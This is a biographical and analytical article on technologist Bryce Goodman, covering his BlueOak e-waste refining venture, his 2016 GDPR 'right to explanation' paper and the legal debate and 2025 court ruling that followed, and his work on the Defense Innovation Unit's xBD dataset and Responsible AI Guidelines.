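# Bryce Goodman: from Oxford research on algorithmic regulation to the US Defense Innovation Unit

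## Education, first company and posts held

Bryce Goodman is an American technologist and philosopher who works on the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI). He is known mainly for a 2016 paper, written with the Oxford statistician Seth Flaxman, on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. The paper popularized the idea that the law gives people a "right to explanation" when an automated system makes a decision about them. It focused on machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from example data rather than from a programmer. Goodman later worked on AI for the US Department of Defense's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and helped to write its guidelines for responsible AI. Before all this, he co-founded a company to extract gold and copper from old circuit boards.

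Most accounts of Goodman's career are short profiles on the websites of organisations that employ him, teach with him or sell his talks. He probably supplied much of the wording, since the same phrases recur across profiles. Only one, *Bryce Goodman* on Coursalytics, a site that lists executive courses, gives dates for his degrees and most of his posts. It contradicts itself in places, so its years are approximate.

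### Deep Springs, Oxford and Singularity University

Goodman began at Deep Springs College, a very small two-year college on a ranch in the California desert, where he took an associate degree in comparative literature. Coursalytics dates his time there to 2004–2006. From 2007 to 2010 he read politics, philosophy and economics at New College, Oxford, and graduated with a first. His profile at the University of Oxford names two philosophers, Julian Savulescu and Roger Crisp, as supervisors of his undergraduate thesis, which dealt with genetic privacy and large biomedical datasets. He came back to the subject in 2016 with a book chapter, *What's Wrong with the Right to Genetic Privacy?*

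In 2010, the year he finished at Oxford, Goodman attended Singularity University in California, which is not an accredited university. New Zealand Geographic's *What goes around* calls it a Google-sponsored incubator, where the challenge was to invent a technology that could affect a billion people within a decade. Goodman attended only in 2010 and Coursalytics lists no degree from it, though several biographies call him a graduate.

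### BlueOak Resources

The company came out of Goodman's stay at Singularity, where Privahini (Priv) Bradoo, a neuroscientist with a Harvard MBA, was on the faculty. According to New Zealand Geographic, Goodman presented the problem of electronic waste to her with a picture of a young girl on a heap of scrapped circuit boards. The picture was from Guiyu, a Chinese town where workers burn electronic waste or bathe it in acid to extract the metal. Bradoo saw a problem she could work on, and the two founded BlueOak Resources, with Bradoo as chief executive.

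BlueOak's business case rested on how rich the scrap is. *Can ‘urban mining’ solve the world’s e-waste problem?* (Noyes, 2014) quotes Bradoo's figures that a ton of printed circuit boards yields roughly ten ounces of gold, and that a mine would have to process a hundred tons of ore or more to match it. American recyclers typically recovered the steel, aluminium and plastic from old devices and shipped the boards to smelters overseas. BlueOak planned to process the boards in the United States, in many small refineries modelled on the "mini-mills" that had made cheap steel from scrap.

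In June 2014 the company broke ground on the first of these refineries, at Osceola, Arkansas. BlueOak Resources' *BlueOak Breaks Ground on First U.S. Urban Mining Refinery* (2014) put the initial investment in the plant at $35 million. The money came from the Arkansas Teachers' Retirement Fund, the Arkansas Development Finance Authority and a group of European and American investors, with help from tax credits for investment in low-income areas. Al Gore, the former vice president, spoke at the ceremony. He was a partner at Kleiner Perkins, a venture capital firm that had already backed BlueOak. BlueOak planned to start production by the end of 2015, process 15 million pounds of scrap a year at first, and bring 50 jobs to the area.

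Construction finished in 2015. That November, shortly after the furnace was installed, molten metal leaked through a hole in it, and the metal and a fire destroyed it. According to Staub (2018), in *Sources say Arkansas PCB refiner is closing*, BlueOak received $10.5 million in insurance payments, and a lawsuit followed between its insurer, the furnace's British supplier Tetronics, and a subcontractor.

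About a year and a half after the fire, the company was preparing to try again. As Staub (2017) described the process in *Arkansas facility readies plasma furnace*, a plasma torch heats shredded boards to between 1,300 and 1,600 degrees Celsius. A third of the material comes off as gas, and another third turns into slag, which BlueOak planned to sell for road-building. The rest is a layer of molten copper containing the gold and other precious metals. Tetronics claimed that the furnace could recover more than 98 per cent of the precious metal. Until the furnace ran, the plant could only shred boards, measure their metal content and send them to Germany.

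In 2017, BlueOak had enough waste available but no working furnace. An Ohio processor, Cohen Electronics, told Staub that it had saved up enough material to meet all of BlueOak's needs. Allen Hershkowitz of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had warned in Noyes's article that the challenge would be getting enough waste to the plant.

By November 2018 only a handful of employees remained at Osceola, and the closure was confirmed before the end of the year. The equipment went to auction in March and April 2019. *Glencore project in the works at former BlueOak site* (Staub, 2019) reports that the mining company Glencore then acquired the site and advertised for about 40 people to shred and sample electronic scrap there. Staub's three reports give no date for the start of commercial smelting at BlueOak and no reason for the closure.

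Goodman's part in these later stages is unclear. By 2015 he was back at Oxford. When Staub sought comment on the closure in 2018, he tried Bradoo, Arkansas subsidiary head Ahab Garas and former executive Mike Hyman, but apparently not Goodman. No biography gives Goodman's title at BlueOak or the date he left. In several, the company appears only as "a cleantech startup", with no mention of what happened to it.

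They also differ on how much money it raised. Coursalytics puts the total at over $50 million, in a financing led by Kleiner Perkins, and Singularity University put it at $50 million in a biography that was online in April 2024. All American Speakers' *Bryce Goodman Biography*, a profile from a speakers' bureau, gives over $100 million from venture capital firms. Staub's figure was more than $35 million, including money from Arkansas state agencies and Silicon Valley investors. He was describing early investment, so later rounds could explain a higher total, or the biographies may add the company's own venture funding to the money for the plant. Either explanation would make $50 million plausible. The $100 million figure appears only in the bureau's profile, which doesn't list funding rounds or dates.

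The Oxford Internet Institute lists three awards from the BlueOak years: Harvard Business School's Best New Venture in 2011, *Forbes*'s "30 under 30" for energy and industry in 2014, and World Economic Forum Technology Pioneer in 2016. The biographies present all three as Goodman's own, but Best New Venture appears to be a prize for a business, and the profile on the World Economic Forum's site, *BlueOak*, covers the company and names neither founder. If the Institute's years are right, the Forum's award came after the furnace fire.

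### The master's degree and the doctorate

Goodman took his Oxford master's degree in 2015–2016 as a Clarendon Scholar. The Oxford Internet Institute, a department that studies the social effects of digital technology, says the scholarship goes to the top 1 per cent of admitted students. Oxford's pages differ on what the degree was. His university profile lists a first-class MSc in philosophy and data science at St Cross College, while the Institute says he was its student in computational social science, which uses large datasets and computer models to study society.

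The two places are compatible, because a graduate student at Oxford belongs to both a college and a department. The two subjects are harder to reconcile, but perhaps both loosely describe what he studied and neither is the title on the certificate. His thesis would fit either subject, since it dealt with explainability and algorithmic discrimination (when a system that learned its rules from data treats a group worse without justification). Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, supervised it. The paper with Flaxman dates from the same period and covers the same subject. Speakers' bureaux have since described the BA and the MSc as "degrees in data science, philosophy, political science and economics", which sounds like more degrees than he holds.

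Around 2020 he began a doctorate in philosophy and AI, again at Oxford. His University of Oxford profile gives no thesis title or supervisor, but it lists his interests at the time as the ethics and governance of AI, disinformation, Buddhist philosophy, and deep ecology, the view that nature has value apart from its use to people.

### The Defense Innovation Unit and other posts

Goodman's best-known post was at the DIU, the Defense Department office that contracts with commercial technology companies for prototypes. It started as the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office. According to the Warsaw Security Forum's biography of Christopher Kirchhoff, one of its founders, the office created a purchasing route for start-ups that now accounts for $80 billion of the department's technology buying.

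A single Coursalytics entry has Goodman at the Defense Innovation Unit from 2017 as both chief strategist for AI and machine learning and adviser on advanced energy and materials. The unit's own *xView Challenges* (2021), a March 2021 slide deck for a panel on its satellite-image contests, lists him as "Consultant, AI/ML Portfolio". Nearly every other source gives his title as Chief Strategist.

He may have received the higher title after that panel, or he may have held both titles at once, as an outside contractor with a strategist's duties. His University of Oxford profile gives some support to the second possibility. It lists him in a single sentence as Chief Strategist and as a current adviser to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a role that ended in 2021 according to Coursalytics. Unless someone updated parts of the page at different times, he was using the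 strategist's title at about the time of the slide deck. The deck is the better evidence for March 2021 itself, because it is dated and his employer produced it.

His work at the unit covered disaster response, supply chains, predictive maintenance (forecasting when equipment will fail), and efforts against disinformation, illegal fishing and human trafficking. He also co-wrote the Responsible AI Guidelines, which the DIU published in November 2021. All American Speakers says he helped grow a portfolio of AI projects worth more than $200 million, while Singularity University's *Bryce Goodman*, a newer biography, says he helped lead programmes worth about $2 billion. Neither biography breaks down its figure, and the larger one covers "AI and emerging-technology programs" in general, so it may include work outside the DIU.

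Alongside his defence work, he held posts in conservation. He was Senior Contributing Scientist and Innovation Fellow at the Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, where he supported projects that used AI for environmental monitoring. Coursalytics dates the post to 2018–2020 but describes it as current in the text above the dates, as Singularity University still did in April 2024. The Cantellus Group, a San Francisco advisory firm, had already described it in the past tense when it announced his appointment there, so the present-tense descriptions are probably out of date.

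According to All American Speakers, Goodman led a programme of AI grants for Oceankind, the ocean foundation of Google co-founder Larry Page and Lucy Southworth. Coursalytics lists him only as a consultant there, from 2019. In an undated interview for Solid Gold Podcasts, *How Humans can Surprise Themselves*, he also talked about machine learning that monitors coral reefs and a project to work out the grammar and dialects of whale calls.

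Goodman took on two public advisory roles in 2020 and 2021. The European Research Council, which funds academic research for the European Union, engaged him as an expert in ethical screening and assessment, a role listed on his Oxford profile as "ethics rapporteur". He was also an external adviser, not a commissioner, for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body set up by Congress. He had returned to Singularity University in 2017 as a lecturer in AI and ethics, and in 2020 he was a scholar-in-residence at the Indian School of Business.

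Sources differ on his role at Cantellus Group. The firm announced him as an Executive Advisor, together with JoAnn Stonier of Mastercard, and a later company release dates both appointments to August 2023. Coursalytics lists him as an adviser from 2021, while his page at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI lists him as a Partner. He could have advised the firm informally before 2023 and become a partner later, but the firm's own releases support only the Executive Advisor title.

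### Position in late 2026

The sources conflict on whether Goodman still works for the DIU. In June 2026 the Institute for Ethics in AI listed the DIU, the Environmental Defense Fund and Cantellus as places where he "has served". All American Speakers, in a profile updated on 27 October 2026, still presents him as the DIU's Chief Strategist and says he is completing his doctorate.

The bureau's date is the later one, but it is weak evidence. AAE Speakers' *Bryce Goodman*, the bureau's profile as of February 2026, contains the same biography word for word. By October the bureau had changed the list of talks and lowered the fee for a live event from $20,000–$30,000 to $10,000–$20,000, but it had not changed the account of his career. Singularity University did rewrite its account. The version online in April 2024 opened with the DIU post, and the one online in October 2026 omits that title.

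He has therefore probably left the DIU, between August 2023, when Cantellus described him as serving there, and June 2026. No source gives a departure date. Web and news searches turn up no newer post, only looser ties. The Institute for Ethics in AI lists him as an affiliate, along with two other Oxford centres, the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics and the Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities. Singularity University offers his sessions to its clients, and the speakers' bureau books him from London and mentions a small consulting practice without naming it.

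It is also unclear whether Goodman completed his doctorate. Coursalytics dates it 2020–2024 but describes it as under way, so 2024 may only have been the expected end date. The Institute for Ethics in AI calls him an Oxford graduate, but his BA and MSc already make him one, and it does not mention a doctorate. The same searches found no completed thesis under his name, though ruling one out would require checking Oxford's thesis archive directly.

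## The right to explanation and algorithmic discrimination

Goodman and Flaxman wrote *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* for a machine learning workshop in New York in the summer of 2016, a few months after the EU adopted the GDPR. They intended the short paper for computer scientists rather than lawyers, and warned that the law could require a complete overhaul of standard techniques because it restricted discrimination by automated systems and gave people a right to explanation.

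### Article 22 and the duty to explain

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. One of the GDPR's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as race, religion or health.

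Goodman and Flaxman thought these rules could apply to credit and insurance scoring, online advertising, recommendation systems and social networks. In their view, the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive already contained a right to explanation, but a directive takes effect only through national legislation. The GDPR applies directly in every member state, and to companies anywhere that process EU residents' data. It allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater.

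Goodman and Seth Flaxman based the right to explanation mainly on Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, which list what a company must tell people about the use of their data. A company that makes automated decisions covered by Article 22 must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 entitles people to the same information on request.

Machine learning decisions can be hard to explain because the method looks for correlations that predict well, without requiring a reason why they hold. Goodman and Flaxman cited three obstacles to explanation identified by the researcher Jenna Burrell: companies conceal their systems, most people cannot read code, and the mathematics of a model with very many variables does not match the way people reason. They thought the GDPR went some way towards addressing the first two, but that the third was a problem for computer scientists. A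 linear model is easy to interpret but captures only simple relationships, while a neural network can capture complicated ones but is very hard to interpret.

They argued that an explanation should at minimum show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that someone could work out whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for a minority applicant, and which features matter most. They pointed to early research on measuring each input's influence without examining the model's internal workings.

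This standard concerns a model as a whole, but the paper's abstract describes a right to an explanation of a particular decision. An applicant who learns that income carries the most weight in a lender's model still doesn't know whether income was the reason for her own refusal. Goodman and Flaxman did not distinguish between these two kinds of explanation, and their critics emphasized the difference.

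### Sensitive data and the cautious lender

On discrimination, Goodman and Flaxman considered two readings of the GDPR's limits on sensitive data and found neither workable. The narrow, or "minimal", reading covers only variables that directly record race, religion and similar traits. A lender could then drop race from its data but keep addresses. If some districts have many minority residents, its decisions would still, in effect, depend on race.

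The broad or "maximal" reading also covers any variable that correlates with a sensitive one. This would include the addresses, but a postcode can also contain legitimate information about the risk of default, and a model without any such variables may be nearly useless. In a large dataset, it may not be possible to find them all. Goodman and Flaxman cited Deloitte consultants who said they could use buying histories and other outside data to predict a life insurance applicant's health about as accurately as a medical exam. Goodman and Flaxman concluded that the rule was ineffective on the narrow reading and infeasible on the broad one.

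They also described "uncertainty bias", which can arise even if the data contain no trace of past prejudice. It requires an under-represented group and a cautious decision-maker. To illustrate it, they generated artificial datasets of 500 people, varying the proportions of white and non-white people. Everyone had the same 95 per cent chance of repaying a loan. A hypothetical lender estimated each applicant's chance of repayment with logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. It approved the loan only if the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of uncertainty around the estimate, was above 90 per cent.

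White applicants always got their loans, but non-white applicants got none when they made up less than 30 per cent of the population, because the lender had too few examples to be confident about them.

A rough calculation reproduces the 30 per cent figure. Suppose the lender knows only each applicant's race, and exactly 95 per cent of each group in the sample repaid. On the log-odds scale that logistic regression uses, the lower end of the interval for a group of *n* people is ln(0.95/0.05) − 1.96/√(*n* × 0.95 × 0.05). With 100 non-white and 400 white people in the sample, this converts to a repayment probability of about 88.5 per cent for non-white applicants and 92.4 per cent for white applicants. With a 90 per cent threshold, the lender therefore refuses every non-white applicant and accepts every white one. A group needs about 145 people, or 29 per cent of the sample, to clear the threshold.

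The calculation also shows that the number of people in a group matters more than the group's share of the sample. In a sample of 5,000, a group would need to make up only about 3 per cent to avoid the bias. But as Goodman and Flaxman pointed out, real systems sort people by combinations of occupation, location and spending, and rare combinations have few people in them. The bias can also grow over time if the system keeps collecting more examples of the groups it already favours.

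Goodman and Flaxman argued that deleting variables does not address uncertainty bias. In their own example, deleting race would address it, because a lender that couldn't see race would have a single interval for all 500 people and would approve everyone. Their claim holds only if other data still separate the groups, as they usually do under the narrow reading, which removes only the sensitive variables themselves.

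The idea came from a paper that Goodman wrote alone in 2016, *Economic Models of (Algorithmic) Discrimination*. His University of Oxford profile lists it as a best paper at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, though the award may have come from one of its workshops. For the model's risk-averse lender, Goodman and Flaxman cite a 1977 labour economics article by Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain, in which employers disfavour a group because they can judge its members less reliably, rather than out of dislike.

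Goodman and Flaxman saw the failure of both readings as a reason to want explanations, because nobody could correct discrimination in a model without understanding how it arose.

### From "will" to "may"

Goodman and Flaxman became less certain about the right to explanation as they revised their paper. In June 2016 they wrote that the law "will also create" the right, and in August that it would "effectively create" it. In the 2017 version, published in *AI Magazine*, they wrote that the law "may also effectively create" the right, and they limited it to decisions that significantly affect the person.

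The paper's legal basis for a right to explanation also changed. AcaWiki's summary of the first version, *EU regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, quotes a passage that relies on the GDPR's recitals, the numbered paragraphs of its preamble. Recital 71 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". By August, Goodman and Flaxman had pointed out that recitals are not themselves law and moved the argument to Articles 13 and 14.

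The first version had already drawn doubts in the press. In Splinter's *EU citizens might get a 'right to explanation'*, the law professor Ryan Calo noted that a company could avoid the rule by putting any human, however badly informed, in the process. He also asked whether a general description of the system would satisfy the rule.

### The case that no such right exists

The fullest rebuttal came in 2017 from three researchers at Goodman's own university, including Luciano Floridi, who had supervised his master's thesis. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the GDPR contained no such right. All three listed the Oxford Internet Institute as an affiliation, as Goodman had on the 2016 paper.

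They began by distinguishing two kinds of explanation. A company can explain how its system works in general, such as what data a credit scoring system uses and what the score is for, or it can explain why the system gave a particular person a particular score. It can give the general explanation at any time, but it can explain an individual decision only after making it. The only exception they allowed was a simple model that the company discloses in full, since people could then predict their own results.

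Wachter and colleagues then looked for a right to an explanation of an individual decision. Article 22 lists human intervention and the chance to give a view and contest a decision, but not an explanation. Only recital 71 mentions one. The EU's Court of Justice had held that a recital may help to interpret a legal rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". They saw no ambiguity in Article 22's list for the recital to resolve, and thought it would be unfair to fine companies for breaching a duty the law had not clearly set out.

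The drafting history seemed to support Wachter and colleagues. In 2013 the European Parliament proposed putting a right to an explanation in the binding article. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, suggested putting it in a recital instead, and the final law followed the Council. The researchers took this to mean that the legislators had left the right out deliberately.

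Articles 13 and 14 failed for a different reason. Companies must provide the information these articles require when they collect the data or soon afterwards, before any decision is made, so it can only be a general account of the system.

Article 15 was harder to dismiss because people can use it after a decision. Wachter and colleagues relied on its wording, which matches that of Articles 13 and 14 and refers to the "envisaged" consequences of the processing, suggesting that these had not yet happened. They also looked at how countries had applied the similar right in the 1995 directive. France and Britain required companies to disclose the factors behind a decision but not their exact weights, and German courts had let the credit agency SCHUFA keep its scoring formula secret. Wachter and colleagues concluded that the GDPR gave people only a limited "right to be informed" about how systems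 work.

Part of this criticism fits the first version of the 2016 paper better than the August version that Wachter and colleagues quoted. They accused Goodman and Flaxman of mixing a non-binding recital with binding articles, but in the August text recital 71 supports only the argument about discrimination. The timing objection to Articles 13 and 14 does apply to that text, and Goodman and Flaxman had no answer to it there. Wachter and colleagues' rebuttal was weakest on Article 15. They admitted that the wording alone could not settle how to read it, and they accepted that courts might one day read a right to explanation into Article 22's "suitable measures".

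### Whether explanations would help

Even a clear right might not do much good. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale argued that people were putting too much hope in a right to explanation. The right would apply only to fully automated decisions with serious effects, and people often wouldn't know that a system had made a decision about them. The explanations computer scientists could produce might not be the "meaningful information" the law required. And while data protection law gives rights to individuals, the harm from algorithms typically comes from how they classify groups.

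In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive information that they can't use to get a better result. They thought the history of the credit industry suggested that transparency rights do not necessarily bring justice. They preferred the parts of the GDPR that apply before anyone has to complain, such as impact assessments and the duty to design systems with privacy in mind, and wanted regulators and campaign groups to be able to review whole systems. They saw promise in explanations that start from one person's case and explore how the model treats similar cases. In a follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they called the combination of Article 22 and recital 71 a "strange mishmash" that could not firmly be said to require explanations in any circumstances.

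Other lawyers defended the right. Ugo Pagallo, whom Wachter and colleagues cite as an opposing view, argued that recitals can alter the rules they accompany. Casey (2018), in *The Next Chapter in the GDPR's "Right to Explanation" Debate*, relied on guidance from Europe's data protection regulators to argue that the right was unambiguous. The regulators had told companies to find simple ways to explain the reasons or criteria behind a decision, though not necessarily to disclose the full algorithm. The guidance was good evidence of how the regulators would enforce the law, but it did not bind the courts.

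### The ruling of February 2025

The Court of Justice settled the main question in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract. An Austrian mobile operator had refused the contract to a woman, identified as CK, after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested her credit was very good.

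An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the company disclosed nothing more and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK went back to court, and the judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company had to disclose. The Court of Justice answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated process worked and the result it produced for them.

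The Court reasoned mainly from the purpose of the law. Article 22 lets people contest a decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The judges cited recital 71 in support but located the right itself in Article 15. They did not discuss the drafting history that Wachter and colleagues had treated as strong evidence.

An expert in the Austrian case had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over its mathematical formula, along with CK's value for each factor. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would count as an explanation, because most people could not follow either. However complex the process, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people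 how much the result would have changed if their data had been different, which is close to the case-by-case approach that Edwards and Veale had found promising.

Companies can no longer refuse access simply by citing trade secrets. They must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally ruled out access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the judges held that the GDPR does not allow this. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), CK's dispute went back to the Austrian court, but the interpretation binds courts in every member state.

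The Court had already dealt with part of Calo's loophole in its December 2023 SCHUFA judgment. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so credit agencies can't avoid Article 22 just because someone else makes the final choice. Article 22 still doesn't cover decisions in which a human really weighs the case.

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act adds a separate right to explanation for decisions that an organisation makes using output from certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, a person affected who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision does not have to be fully automated. The Act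 originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this right. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, and separately proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR. Neither proposal had become law at the start of 2026, and later amendments may have changed the position.

### What held up

Goodman and Flaxman correctly claimed that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them, though they had not proved it. The right comes from Article 15, which the 2016 paper mentions only in passing as a right of access. The 2017 wording, that the GDPR "may" create such a right, fairly described the law at that time. Wachter and colleagues correctly argued that a recital cannot create a right by itself and that the GDPR's version of the right would apply to a limited set of decisions, but they were wrong about Article 15.

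The minimum standard in the 2016 paper also looks reasonable now. Goodman and Flaxman wanted people to learn how inputs relate to predictions, and the Court asks for something similar about the person's own data. Their warning of a complete overhaul of machine learning was a less accurate reading of the law. The Court required an explanation that an ordinary person can understand, which may still be difficult to produce for a neural network, but it did not forbid complex models or require companies to publish them.

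The ruling helps much less with discrimination, the other half of the paper. An applicant might learn from an explanation of her refusal that she would have got the loan with a different postcode, but she would not learn that the lender was refusing most people from her ethnic group, or that those people would have repaid as reliably as anyone else. Edwards and Veale's point about groups therefore still holds.

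Goodman had raised a similar concern in his work on auditing. His master's thesis, *Big Data's Crooked Timbers*, was about algorithmic discrimination under the GDPR, as was a 2016 conference paper, *A Step Towards Accountable Algorithms?* In a law journal article, *Discrimination, Data Sanitisation and Auditing* (2016, though his Oxford profile dates it to 2017), he connected the problem to the economics of discrimination. He examined how well the GDPR's approach worked and gave algorithm audits an important role. An auditor with access to the cautious lender's records could compare approvals across the two groups and find the disparity, even if no single applicant had enough information to suspect it.

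## Responsible AI at the Defense Innovation Unit

Goodman's papers on auditing were about checking automated systems from the outside, usually after they were built. The DIU buys systems, so it can ask for evidence before it pays. Goodman co-authored two of its public projects, but other people led them. One is xBD, a dataset of satellite images for assessing disaster damage, and the other is the Responsible AI Guidelines for contractors.

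### xBD and the xView2 contest

After an earthquake or hurricane, responders need to know which buildings are damaged and how badly. When the DIU took up the problem, agencies were sending people to inspect the buildings within 24 to 48 hours, which is dangerous. Satellites can photograph the area safely, but analysts then had to review the images by hand. To save time, many marked each building only as damaged or undamaged.

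In *xBD*, Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues (2019) set out to provide enough labelled examples to automate the job. They collected images of 19 disasters, including a tsunami in Indonesia and wildfires in Portugal. Annotators first outlined every building in the picture taken before each disaster, because a fire or flood may leave too little of a building to outline afterwards. The team then laid these outlines over the later picture, and annotators graded each building from 0 (no damage) to 3 (destroyed). Experts from NASA, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the California Air National Guard checked a random sample, and found and corrected mistakes in 2 to 3 per cent of the labels. After the grading, the team shifted the later pictures slightly to line up the buildings with the outlines, because the two pictures were often taken from different angles.

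A model trains on these labels by predicting a building's grade, comparing the prediction with the annotators' grade and adjusting its parameters to reduce the error. The team built a baseline, a simple model for others to beat, from two neural networks. One found the buildings and the other graded them. Training penalized the grading network more for being off by two levels than by one.

The dataset contains 850,736 building annotations over 45,362 square kilometres, but probably only half as many buildings. The graded buildings and the 14,011 that annotators could not classify add up to 425,368, exactly half the published total, so that total seems to count each building once before the disaster and once after.

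About three-quarters of the graded buildings had no damage, so a program that always answered "no damage" would usually be right but would never find a damaged building. Gupta and colleagues therefore scored the baseline by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall. For a given damage grade, precision is the share of the baseline's assignments that are correct, and recall is the share of buildings with that level of damage that the baseline correctly identifies.

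| Grade | What annotators looked for | Buildings | Baseline recall | Baseline F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no damage | No sign of water, burns or structural damage | 313,033 | 0.533 | 0.663 |
| 1, minor | Partial burning, water around the building, missing roof parts, cracks | 36,860 | 0.113 | 0.144 |
| 2, major | Partial collapse of a wall or roof, water or mud around the building | 29,904 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
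| 3, destroyed | Scorching, full collapse, burial in water or mud, or no building left | 31,560 | 0.432 | 0.466 |

The baseline found buildings reasonably well. Its outlines scored 0.66 for overlap with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match. It graded damage poorly, with an overall F1 of 0.2654, and recognised fewer than one in 200 of the buildings with major damage. Gupta and colleagues blamed the uneven mix of training examples and the small visual difference between minor and major damage. The damage scale may also have contributed, since its descriptions of both grades mention water around a building.

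The DIU then invited outside teams to do better in a contest called xView2, which ran until November 2019. The Department of Defense's *Eye In the Sky* announced $150,000 in prize money and three ways to enter. Teams could publish their models as open source, license them to the government, or keep all rights and let the DIU only test the models. FEMA and Cal Fire, California's fire service, were among the partners. The department expected the results to help responders find blocked roads, plan routes around them and decide where to send resources.

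Ritwik Gupta, the dataset's lead author, told MIT Technology Review in February 2023 that the California National Guard and Australia's geospatial intelligence agency had used xView2 after wildfires. He also said that United Nations search-and-rescue teams had used it in Adıyaman after that month's earthquake in Turkey, and that it had helped workers find damaged areas they did not know about. Gupta helped build the system, and his account included no error rates from the field.

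Goodman's share of the work is hard to determine. He was second of ten authors on a shorter conference paper about xBD and fifth of nine on the full paper, which does not describe each author's contribution. He and Nirav Patel were the two authors from the DIU, while most of the others worked at Carnegie Mellon University or its Software Engineering Institute. The company CrowdAI built the annotation tool.

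### From five principles to a contractor's worksheet

The guidelines grew out of five principles that the Defense Department adopted in February 2020. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had recommended them in its *DIB AI Principles supporting document* after a 12-month study. Under these principles, military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Broadly, people must stay answerable for the system, take steps to limit unintended bias, and be able to understand how it was made. The system must also work safely within a defined use, and its operators must be able to switch it off.

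These principles gave companies little idea of what to do on a particular contract. Jared Dunnmon, the DIU's technical director for AI, told Federal News Network that vendors would ask what the principles required of them. The question came up often because of how the DIU buys. It publishes a short description of a military need, signs contracts within months and runs a prototype for a year or two, often with companies new to defence work. If the prototype succeeds, the department can buy it on a larger scale.

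In March 2020 the DIU began testing ways to apply the principles to its own prototypes, including projects in predictive health, underwater autonomy and supply chain analysis. It published the results on 15 November 2021. According to Vergun's *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*, the team had spent 18 months working with the Software Engineering Institute and consulting academics, officials and companies. Carol Smith and Alexandrea Van Deusen took part for the Institute, as they described in its podcast (2022).

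Brookings (2022) credited Dunnmon with leading the guidelines' development when introducing him at a panel discussion. Goodman was a co-author, and his earlier work on explanation and discrimination made him an obvious choice, but no source attributes particular passages or questions to him.

The result was a 33-page document with flow charts and worksheets. It covered only the DIU's own contracts, a small fraction of military purchasing, according to FedScoop's *DOD organizations plot implementation of ethical AI in new guidance*. Dunnmon said the unit could write the guidelines into a contract's statement of work and milestones.

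### The questions at each stage

In planning, the team must first define the task by stating what goes into the system, what comes out, how it will measure performance and how well the existing method works. Dunnmon reasoned that without a benchmark nobody can tell whether the system is worth its cost. The team must also establish where its data come from and why they are relevant, identify the users and other people affected, and work out who the system could hurt and how, a step called "harms modelling".

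During development, engineers plan for flawed data, attacks on the data and outside audits. FedScoop quotes the document's warning that "more data is not always better", because historical records can reproduce old biases about race or sex. Goodman and Flaxman raised a similar problem in 2016.

After deployment, the team keeps testing whether the system performs its task and whether new data have made it worse, and repeats the assessment of harms. Dunnmon stressed that the setting can change enough that the assumptions behind a model no longer hold, so a system that passed its tests at launch may fail later.

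According to the document, some proposed national security systems "may have no route to responsible deployment", and it is acceptable for a team to abandon one. Dunnmon said some prospective users had looked at the cost of maintaining an AI system and doubted it was worthwhile, and that they might be right.

The document includes two case studies. One is a health project with Google, Jenoptik and Enlitic, apparently a microscope that displays an AI model's findings to help pathologists detect cancer. The other is "Countering Foreign Malign Influence", a project with the software company Quantifind. Quantifind's *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department's "Ethical Principles for AI"* describes a system that searches public and commercially available information for links between people and organisations, including some who try to hide their identities, and assembles the links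 into a knowledge graph, a network of names and relationships that an analyst can search.

At the planning stage, Quantifind found that answering the written questions got known problems "on the table" between the company and the government. When building the system, the partners had to weigh the better performance of larger language models against the biases and erratic results they can introduce. They also learned to measure the whole system as well as each model in it, because errors can accumulate across models. In a hypothetical system of three models working in sequence, if each is right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 86 per cent of the time.

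Once the system was in use, military analysts continued to check and inform its models. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU successfully transitions prototypes to counter foreign malign influence* reports that the company applied the guidelines in all three phases and won a production contract in September 2022.

The case shows that a company could complete the process and still deliver a product, but it is weaker evidence that the process improved the product. Quantifind wrote that the guidelines mirrored many of its existing practices, and a company seeking a government contract had little reason to criticize them.

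### Goodman's defence of the guidelines

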